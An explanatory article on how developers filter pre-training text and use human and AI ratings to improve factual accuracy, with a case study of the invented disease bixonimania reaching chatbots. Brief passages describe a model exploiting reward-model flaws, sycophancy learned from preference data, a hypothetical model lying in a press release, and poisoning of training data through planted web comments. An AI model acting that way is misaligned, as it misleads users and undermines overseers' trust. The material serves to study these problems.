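# Training data filtering and human-assisted evaluation for factual accuracy in language models

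## Why do language models say false things, and where can training step in?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about drugs, laws and dates much as they would ask a search engine. Many of the answers are right, but the wrong ones are hard to spot because they are written just as fluently. A model's factual accuracy is the degree to which its checkable statements are true.

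Developers work on accuracy at two points. They choose the text for pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large collection of documents. They also have people, increasingly with help from AI, judge what the model writes. Those judgements are used in post-training, the later stages, in which the model learns from example answers and from ratings of its own answers.

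### What a model takes from text

Pre-training starts with tokens. Software cuts every document into these units, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters, and the model tries to predict each token from the ones before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of these small predictions:

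P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the real text more probable. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which is about 0.1 at 90 per cent and about 4.6 at 1 per cent. This penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so training makes a false sentence that many pages repeat more probable than a true one that appears once. The training text "inevitably contains errors and half-truths", as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) put it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

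The result is a base model, which continues text and does not yet reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly names George W. Bush, but then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009, as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, also names Bush, but then gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

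Researchers disagree about how far post-training can change what a model knows, rather than how it replies. Supporters of the "superficial alignment hypothesis" hold that a model learns almost everything it knows in pre-training and that post-training mostly teaches format. Lambert thinks this underestimates post-training, and he expects developers to keep increasing the computing power they use for it. Post-training took only about 5 per cent of the computing power for DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model. But he agrees that the base model sets most of the finished model's potential, which suggests that it will be hard to add facts in post-training that the model did not learn in pre-training.

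### How ratings become a training signal

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the form OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. The base model first trains on example answers, with the same next-token objective as before, and learns to respond to questions by answering them. It then produces several answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Each choice gives a preference pair, which consists of a chosen answer and a rejected one.

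The pairs go into a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for any answer. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater would prefer A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 88 per cent. Training the reward model widens the score gap between chosen and rejected answers until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as it can. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits how far the language model can exploit flaws in the reward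 model's scores.

This process favors true answers only if the rater did. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the best of those available, and all of them may be wrong. The formula also uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every score would not change how the reward model works, so no particular score means "true". Each score applies to the whole answer, so a rater who prefers a clear, friendly reply of ten sentences with one wrong date in it also rewards the wrong date.

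*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers in production keep repeating the cycle with new comparisons and updated reward models. Developers have also added rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, though biographies and medical advice seldom come with an answer key. They also use AI models as raters. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings have little noise but more bias. This matters for accuracy because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many ratings and systematic ones do not.

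### False answers, and true ones that do harm

Bad answers have different origins, and the origin largely decides whether a data filter or a rater has a chance against them. (A filter is a rule or classifier that decides which documents, or parts of them, enter the training data.)

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023. When a user asks it in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo because its training documents support that answer, although Paris had since hosted the games. This is a learned falsehood, a false statement that a model repeats because its training data contained it. The documents here were true when people wrote them, but a page that was false from the start can have the same effect.

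Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If the model had learned a wrong date from a web page, it would probably have repeated that date each time. The varying answers suggest that it never learned the fact well and produced a plausible date instead. A plausible false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that some hallucinations would remain even if the training text had no errors.

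Other errors concern a document that the user supplies. In a case from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), Google was founded in 2001 according to the supplied text, but the model answers 1998. The answer is factually correct but contradicts the document, so it fails a user who wanted a summary, though it happens to help one who was checking the company's history.

Finally, an answer can be harmful because it is accurate, as with correct instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists balancing factuality against this kind of risk among the problems that still need work.

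| Output | Could a data filter reach it? | Could a rater catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned falsehood | Yes, if the filter tests for truth; no, if the text was true when written | Yes, with a source that does not share the error |
| Hallucination about a poorly learned fact | Only indirectly; there may be no document to remove | Yes, with a reliable source to check against |
| Contradiction of a supplied document | Hardly; the document arrives after training | Yes, by reading the document |
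| Accurate but harmful answer | Yes, by removing the dangerous subject matter | Yes, if the instructions ask about harm; a check for accuracy lets it through |

A filter against dangerous knowledge removes true statements on purpose, so a developer who judged it only by factual accuracy would mistake those removals for failures.

Researchers use the word "hallucination" in two senses. Kalai and colleagues use it for any plausible falsehood. Bang and colleagues reserve it for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input. By their definition, the Tokyo answer is not a hallucination, but the 1998 answer is, even though it is correct. The broad sense suits raters, who can see that a statement is false but seldom where it came from. The narrow sense is more useful for deciding what to repair, because deleting documents helps most when a document caused the error.

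### Accuracy and honesty

A model can also have the right information and state something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates accuracy from honesty. Accuracy is how well a model's beliefs, meaning what it represents as true, match the facts. Honesty is how well its statements match those beliefs. The paper defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true.

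They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, with nothing in the prompt pushing it towards a falsehood. They leave open whether a model believes things in the human sense. They ask three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the replies conflict, they record "no belief". DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, so by that standard it had no belief to be dishonest about.

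One of their propositions is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 per cent. Suppose a model gives that figure when asked directly, then writes a much lower one into a press release because the user wants good news. That model is accurate but dishonest, whereas a model that gives the same wrong answer, Tokyo, in every setting is inaccurate but honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a similar distinction between dishonesty and incompetence, but cautions that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

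Raters can usually see the statement and look up the facts, but they cannot see the model's belief. They can therefore mark an answer false without knowing whether the belief was wrong or the statement departed from it. Filtering acts on the belief by changing what the model learns from. Ratings act more directly on the statement, and they can push it away from the truth as well as towards it. Lambert mentions sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth, as one of the biases that can pass from preference data into a model.

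### One false claim, from web page to verdict

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly came from the blue light of screens and caused sore eyes and pink eyelids. The team published two blog posts and two preprints, papers that have not been peer reviewed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The preprints contained obvious clues that the disease was fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was made up.

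Sun, Yim and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information*, would class this as misinformation, a term they use for both deliberate falsehoods and innocent mistakes because the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the author's intent. The same difficulty applies to a filter, which has only the text and perhaps the web address to work from.

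The earliest chance to stop the claim is when training text is collected. Osmanovic Thunström relied on Common Crawl, a non-profit that has gathered web pages since 2007 and supplies much of the raw text for training, to pick up her pages. The next chance is filtering. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalled expecting some form of filter to catch the preprints and being surprised that there was none. Developers do filter training text, though, and one common tool is the quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by how closely they resemble text that somebody chose as good. A preprint with a methods section and references may well resemble that text. Anyone who read the methods section would have noticed the joke and stopped there, but a classifier that scores resemblance might miss it.

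If the pages get through the filter, each copy seen during pre-training makes "bixonimania" a slightly more probable continuation after words about blue light and sore eyelids. Four pages are a tiny part of a web crawl, but other people added more. A peer-reviewed paper cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. A filter would be even less likely to reject that paper than the original pages. Post-training then teaches the model to answer a worried patient helpfully.

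By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the answers suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first, then her disease once she had ruled those out.

The chatbots may have picked up the false information partly or entirely from the live web, which they can read while they answer. A few months is a short time for a new page to pass through a crawl, a training run and a product release. Filtering pre-training data can't remove a page that a chatbot fetches after the user has asked a question. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, still got misinformation from several models when it asked about false claims circulating online, both before and after it had written about those claims.

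Raters have the last chance to correct a false answer during training. Suppose a rater compares two answers about bixonimania, a fake disease. One is a confident explanation, and the other is an admission of not knowing of any such condition, with a suggestion to see an optician. A rater who judges by tone may well choose the confident answer. So might a conscientious rater who searched for the disease in 2024 and found the two preprints but didn't open them. The same search now should turn up a Wikipedia page on the fake disease, and the preprint server has removed both papers.

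Enough such wrong verdicts would teach the reward model to score a named diagnosis above an admission of ignorance, and reinforcement learning could carry that preference over to questions about real diseases. Correct verdicts would have the opposite effect, though the false association may survive in the language model's parameters. An AI rater would cost a fraction as much as a human one, but if it learned from the same crawl, it may also treat bixonimania as a real disease.

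## How is pre-training data filtered, and does any filter check for truth?

Almost no filter checks for truth. Developers filter web text by its language, its layout, how repetitive it is and how much it resembles text they already consider good. A false article in clean prose can do well on all of these. Gaperon, a French project, comes closest to checking for truth. It had a language model give text a single label based on six qualities, only one of which was accuracy.

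Companies often treat their filtering as a trade secret, so the best evidence comes from datasets whose makers published their methods. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb and a more strictly filtered version, FineWeb-Edu, both from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes DCLM-Baseline. The Allen Institute for AI built Dolma 3 for the model described in *Olmo 3* (2025). All these datasets draw mainly on Common Crawl. Li and colleagues started with 200 billion of its documents, or 240 trillion tokens.

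### From web page to clean text

A crawl saves whole pages, including menus, cookie notices and code, so developers first have to extract the main text. Li and colleagues trained small models on text from different extraction methods and scored them on 22 language tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Models trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text files scored 20.7, while those trained on text from two programs that strip out more clutter scored 24.1 and 24.5.

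The next steps are simple tests. The table shows FineWeb's version of each test and the likely result for an article, written in good English and without the jokes, that presents the invented eye disease bixonimania as real.

| Step | What it measures | FineWeb's rule | The bixonimania article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Whether the site is on a list | Drop listed adult sites | Passes |
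| Language identification | How likely the text is to be English | Keep scores of 0.65 or more | Passes with a high score |
| Repetition | Share of characters in duplicated lines | Drop at 10 per cent or more | Passes; close to zero |
| Punctuation | Share of lines that end with a punctuation mark | Drop at 12 per cent or less | Passes; most lines are full sentences |
| Line length | Share of lines under 30 characters | Drop at 67 per cent or more | Passes |
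| Duplicate removal | Overlap in five-word sequences with other pages | Keep one of each group of near-copies | One copy passes, and so do reworded versions |

Penedo and colleagues found the last few limits by experiment. They computed more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl and looked for values that were more common in the worse one. This gave them 16 candidate rules, and they trained small models on text filtered by each. They kept the three rules that raised benchmark scores most, which together removed about 22 per cent of tokens and raised the average score by about 1 per cent. A rule that removed false statements would also have had to raise benchmark scores to be kept.

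Rules about form also let through a lot of unwanted text. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, reports that such rules failed to remove gambling pages, advertising and text written to rank well in search engines, because the grammar was fine. A polite article about a disease that doesn't exist would pass these rules even more easily.

Duplicate removal comes closest to affecting how often a model sees a claim. FineWeb uses a method called MinHash, which turns a document's five-word sequences into 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If s is the share of their distinct five-word sequences that both documents contain, the chance of a match is

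P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The chance that FineWeb's duplicate filter matches two documents is about 77 per cent when they share three-quarters of their word sequences and about 5 per cent when they share half. A press release that many sites copy word for word therefore shrinks to roughly one copy, but a rumour that a hundred people retell in their own words stays in the data a hundred times. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each of its 96 crawl snapshots, so a page that stays online for years can appear many times. When Penedo and colleagues tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots, the 10 per cent of text that survived in the old crawl they examined was worse than the 90 per cent removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords.

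### How a quality classifier works

The quality classifier runs after the rules. For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues trained fastText, a small and very fast program, to distinguish positive from negative examples by their words and word pairs, using about 200,000 documents of each kind. The positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly AI-written instructions and answers, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The negatives were random web pages that had passed the earlier rules. The researchers then scored every document with the classifier and kept the top 10 per cent.

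The score estimates how likely a document is to belong with the positive examples, which *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes as resemblance. Because fastText is simple, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) could calculate how strongly each word moves the score in *Predictive Data Selection*. The words that raise it most include "Why" (+672), "Answer:" (+620) and "Question:" (+448), while "Posted" (−450), "Comments" (−377) and "2012" (−279) lower it. The sites that gained most were question-and-answer forums on physics, maths and programming.

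*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found signs that a classifier built this way scores news articles lower because they don't look like questions and answers. If so, it would probably score a bixonimania page that opened with "Why do my eyes hurt after using a screen?" higher than an accurate news report on the hoax.

Li and colleagues also tried Wikipedia as the source of positive examples. The resulting model scored 35.7 on their 22 tasks, compared with 41.0 when they used the instructions and Reddit posts. They kept the instructions and Reddit posts, which was sensible given their goal, but this meant choosing text that reads like a helpful reply over an encyclopedia with citations.

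FineWeb-Edu filters pages using a written description of good text instead of examples. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. A page earns points if it contains basic educational information, introduces key concepts and suits classroom use. No point depends on the page being correct, though Llama may give a page a lower score if it recognises a claim as nonsense and therefore unsuitable for teaching. The team trained a much smaller model to predict Llama's scores and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of time on high-end graphics processors (GPUs). They kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which contained 1.3 trillion tokens. A cut-off of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

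The FineWeb-Edu score appears to depend on a page's style as well as on what it teaches. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia articles while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers shifted even more. Between 5 and 7 per cent of documents went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. The rewriting model may have changed some content by accident, but that is unlikely to explain a rise in all 26 subject areas examined.

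The labels are part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people score 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. These were pages where the rewriting had made a large difference, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. The small model that does the mass scoring also processes at most 512 tokens, about a page of text, so it would miss signs of a hoax at the end of a paper, such as an acknowledgment thanking the crew of the Starship Enterprise.

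Quality classifiers disagree about which web pages are good. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), an Nvidia dataset paper, listed the 1,000 websites that contributed most to the text scored highly by FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and did the same for a DCLM-style classifier. Only 368 sites appeared on both lists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection tested DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers against quality labels that its staff had assigned by hand. DCLM's classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 65 per cent of the time and FineWeb-Edu's did so 52 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Reflection had deliberately picked hard cases, but on ordinary web pages labelled by a language model, the figures were still only 60 and 66 per cent respectively.

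Dolma 3 refines this by setting a separate quality cut-off for each topic. According to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, one classifier sorts pages by topic, then a fastText classifier scores their quality. The bixonimania article would have to meet the cut-off for health pages. Separate cut-offs keep a wider range of subjects in the data, but the score still doesn't measure whether the disease exists.

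### How much text survives

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured what these steps keep by applying filters from the DCLM recipe to a random Common Crawl sample of about 670 million tokens. This was part of an experiment on whether large models need filtering at all.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Repetition rules only | 45.3% |
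| Stop words only (at least two uses of common words such as "the" and "of") | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb: all of the above and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb plus duplicate removal and the quality classifier | 2.1% |

The first three figures come from running each filter alone on the full sample, so they aren't cumulative. If the three filters worked independently, together they would keep about 6 per cent of the sample (0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504). RefinedWeb includes all three and more, yet it keeps 13 per cent, so the filters must remove many of the same pages. For example, a page of Chinese product listings fails both the English test and the stop-word test.

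The last two rows do form a sequence. RefinedWeb keeps a little under half of the English text (13 out of 28.2), and the final steps keep about a sixth of what remains. In the full DCLM pool, 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens remained, or 1.6 per cent. This share is probably lower because a larger collection contains more copies of each page.

Graf and colleagues report pass rates for Dolma 3 that can be multiplied, because each filter received only what the previous one had passed. They studied web pages into which they had inserted comments. The first set of rules passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, the English filters passed 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of what was left, so 5.5 per cent of the pages passed all three stages.

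A filter's rejection rate, even one of 98 per cent of the web, does not show whether the remaining text is more accurate. Most of the discarded text in the DCLM sample failed the English test, which removes true and false statements alike. Mohri and colleagues say they did not find large amounts of false text in Common Crawl that looks just like high-quality text, which is mildly reassuring. But their main measure was how well models predict other collections of text, which does not test whether the text is true.

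### Why developers don't check every claim

The quality classifier for Gaperon, a set of French and English models, was trained on labels meant to reflect factual accuracy, among other criteria. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality. Their instructions listed content accuracy first, meaning factual reliability and credible sources, followed by clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. They then trained a small classifier to predict the labels from the first 512 tokens of each document. It labelled 7.5 billion documents in about 3,600 GPU hours.

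The procedure includes no search for evidence, so a false claim loses marks only if Llama recognises it or the page looks unreliable, and a fluent page could make up the loss on the other five criteria. The small classifier is less able to catch false claims because it relies on visible signs of inaccuracy, such as miracle cures and missing sources. Detecting these probably does remove some falsehoods, but a page that correctly dates Google's founding to 1998 looks just like one that says 2001.

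Looking up each claim would avoid this problem but would be expensive. Suppose that web text contains one checkable claim every 50 tokens. FineWeb would then contain 300 billion claims, and checking them at a tenth of a cent each would cost $300 million. By comparison, FineWeb-Edu's 6,000 GPU hours would cost perhaps $20,000 at a few dollars an hour. Speed matters to developers even for much simpler judgements. *MoganBert-TR* used a good classifier to train a fastText version because the original, at about 97 documents a second, was too slow. The fastText version handled nearly 9,000 documents a second.

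A checker also needs a reference that doesn't share the error, and many false sentences belong in the training data. Novels are full of them, and a good article about bixonimania has to state the false claim to refute it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) addresses a related difficulty in filtering harmful text. Its taxonomy separates pages that discuss conspiracy theories from pages that spread health disinformation. It uses classifiers that sort pages by topic and intent because, by the paper's account, manual curation is infeasible for trillions of tokens. Such a filter could catch a page that promotes a familiar conspiracy theory, but it would probably classify a calm page about an unfamiliar disease as harmless.

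### Trusted sources, extra copies and rewriting

Instead, developers decide which sources to trust and how often to train on them. A source's share of training is its number of unique tokens multiplied by the average number of passes over them, divided by the total number of training tokens, counting repeats. In the mix for Reflection's model Beam, science and technical text makes up about 20 per cent of the unique tokens but 24 per cent of training, because it is used 2.1 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for English web pages.

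In 2023, Meta gave the most factual sources extra weight in the training data for Llama 2, hoping to reduce hallucinations. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a similar approach for an earlier Olmo model from the Allen Institute for AI, in which a later training stage combined filtered web pages with more academic and encyclopedic material. Without such extra weight, reference works make up very little of the training data. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues.

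The benefit of adding other sources depends on the web text they are mixed with. Li and colleagues replaced a third of their web text with Wikipedia, books, research papers, programming answers and code. This raised scores by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three loosely filtered datasets but lowered them by 1.2 points for DCLM-Baseline. The scores come from general language tasks, so they don't show whether the extra sources made the models more factual.

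Giving a trusted source extra weight also gives extra weight to its errors. A policy of repeating academic papers would repeat the peer-reviewed paper that described bixonimania as an emerging condition, but not a blog post that exposed the hoax.

Developers also have models rewrite documents into cleaner or more useful forms. For the stage after Beam's pre-training, Reflection turned research papers and textbooks into tutorials and worked problems. *Beam Model Technical Report* says that the team compared results with published answers, ran code where it could, and had language models judge technical accuracy and faithfulness to the source. These checks do test for truth to some extent, but they cover material for a stage of 850 billion tokens, compared with 23.8 trillion in pre-training. A faithful rewrite repeats the source's mistakes, and Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds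 of planted claims survived rewriting. Rewritten text may also pass a quality filter more easily, given Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's findings on Wikipedia style.

### What developers disclose

Reflection's account of Beam is unusually detailed for a company. It began with 111 trillion tokens of web text, excluding non-English pages, which it processed separately. Removing duplicates reduced this to 52.7 trillion, rules about form to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers to 9.7 trillion. Reflection divided its general English text into twenty quality tiers, kept the top nine, and repeated the best of them up to about twice.

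Reflection also found that the usual rules about form, at their standard settings, would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens in the web pages it had chosen on maths, code and science. It therefore separated technical pages from the rest first and wrote different rules for them.

Reflection says less about what it means by quality. It trained its English classifier on several hundred thousand labels from a language model. The report describes that model only as a strong one with a handwritten prompt, so it is unclear how much a factual error would lower a page's label. Reflection chose between classifiers mainly by how much computing power they saved in training.

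Open projects make their filters easier to examine. The Gaperon team published its labelling prompt, and Graf and colleagues could run Dolma 3's filters themselves because the Allen Institute for AI had released them. Other projects can also reuse published prompts. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses FineWeb-Edu's 2024 prompt, which describes good teaching material, to build filters for other languages, adding only information about the language.

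Many developers reveal much less. Li and colleagues complained in 2024 that even for Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose parameters anyone can download, the documentation described the training data only coarsely, if at all. Without more detail, outsiders can't tell which examples of good text a filter was built to match, or whether anyone considered the truth of those examples.

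## Would a training set without errors produce a model without errors?

A base model, which has only gone through pre-training, would still make errors even if its developer could delete every false sentence on the web, including every page that presents bixonimania as real. If a user gave the model a person's name followed by "was born on", and that person's birthday was not in its training data, the model would still produce a date, and the date would usually be wrong.

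Kalai and colleagues proved this intuition in September 2025. In the version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), they concluded that removing errors from the training text and adding examples of "I don't know" would not prevent most hallucinations.

### Turning a writer into a marker

Recognising a true sentence is in some sense easier than writing one, because a writer has to reject all the false alternatives. The proof turns a language model into a classifier that sorts true texts from false ones, then shows that the model must write errors at least about twice as often as the classifier makes mistakes.

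Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible texts a model might write, which exclude gibberish, into valid texts, V, and errors, E. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set. An error is a text that contains at least one plausible falsehood, and "I don't know" counts as valid. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it writes a text in E.

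The classifier's task is called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are random picks from E. A language model can take this test as follows:

1. Compute the probability that the model would write the text in question, by multiplying its predictions for each token.
2. Compare the result with 1/|E|, which is the probability each error would have if the model wrote nothing but errors and chose among them evenly.
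3. Label the text valid if its probability is above this threshold, and an error if it is not.

The share of test items that get the wrong label is err_iiv. The theorem is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between two shares: the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold, and the share of the training text that does.

The classifier can err by accepting a false text or by rejecting a true one. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes any false text above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model's errors of this kind are at least twice the classifier's. If the true texts that the classifier rejects make up 20 per cent of the training text, they make up 10 per cent of the test. When δ is zero, 20 per cent of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be false, because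 there are only |V| true texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

The term δ is a weak measure of calibration, or how well a model's probabilities match how often things occur. Kalai and colleagues compare it to checking whether a weather forecaster's average forecast of rain matches how often it rains. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero. If the texts above the threshold had too little total probability, scaling their probabilities up by the same small factor would lower the training penalty, so ordinary training should already have made that correction.

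### The birthday example

In this example, 1,000 people come up equally often, and each has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. That gives 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3 per cent. The training text gives the birthdays of 800 of these people, all correctly. The table shows what the theorem implies for four models that this training could produce.

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
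|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the 800 known birthdays 80% of the time, and otherwise guesses dates for the other 200 people | 10% | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Only repeats the 800 known birthdays | 10% | 20% | None | 0 |
| Always writes "I don't know", which the training text never does | 50% | 100% | None | 0 |
| Picks a person and a date at random | 50% | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The first model is the best that calibrated training can produce here, and it is still wrong a fifth of the time. The next two are never wrong, but their output doesn't match the source of the training text, which mentions all 1,000 people and doesn't consist of "I don't know". The random guesser also has a δ of zero, so calibration in this sense doesn't show that a model has learned any facts.

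A real developer can't count the people whom the training text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues estimate the share left out with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples. If many facts appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. In the example above, about 1,600 mentions would typically leave out 200 of the 1,000 people, or 20 per cent, and mention about 320 people once. The singleton rate is 320 out of 1,600, which is also 20 per cent, though those 320 are 40 per cent of the people who do appear.

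This leads to the paper's best-known claim, that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The ideal learner in the proof gets all the once-mentioned birthdays right and makes errors only about people it has never read about, so the claim is not that models get the once-mentioned birthdays wrong.

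"About" covers some small print. For birthdays, with N training examples, the full bound is

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is 18 per cent for 100 million examples but only about 8 per cent for a million.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of the singleton bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which they presented at a theory conference in 2024. That version did not include prompts or allow a model to say "I don't know". The 2025 paper added both, along with the link to classification, which also covers errors unrelated to rare facts.

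Some of those errors occur because the model is too weak for its task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, a 1980s design that predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its prediction depends only on "out of". If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind" and both openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much perfect text it trains on. Letter counting may be a modern case. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it repeatedly answered 2 or 3 instead of 1, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably.

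### What the proof assumes

The assumption of perfect training text favors the model, since errors in the text would probably add to the model's own errors. The other assumptions limit where the result applies.

The singleton bound assumes that facts follow no pattern, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. It also assumes that each fact has one fixed wording, that users' questions cover the same things in the same proportions as the training text, and that there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is 1, so the general bound guarantees nothing, although Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple choice.

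Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, dispute the first of these assumptions, at least for science. A model has to read that *The Shining* came out in 1977, but it can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the comparison. They argue that scientific discoveries lie between these cases, because existing data make some unseen statements more plausible than others. The original Kalai–Vempala framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which leaves a model almost no chance of discovering anything.

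To test this, they trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data, then counted how many proposals exactly matched results that appeared after the models' knowledge cut-offs. A larger share of these facts consistently led to more matches. A developer who removed rare facts to reduce hallucination might therefore also lose some correct new ideas.

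A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration, but this prevents hallucination only if it makes the model stick to statements in its training data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used the original framework, where a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia doesn't contain. They proved that a model that produces statements from outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone can't prevent this.

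Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer from a database and a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. A chatbot can also search the web for a birthday it never learned. Kalai and colleagues even say that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in their sense, because it should withhold guesses that a base model would make. OpenAI's GPT-4 did become less calibrated during reinforcement learning, but that alone doesn't show that it guessed less. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing that remains after post-training to tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

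### What happens in trained models

The theorem describes an ideal learner, so it needs checking against trained models. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran controlled simulations and found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the total. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, as the δ term would allow. The training set had only about 5,000 examples, so it is hard to know how much of this carries over to models trained on a web crawl.

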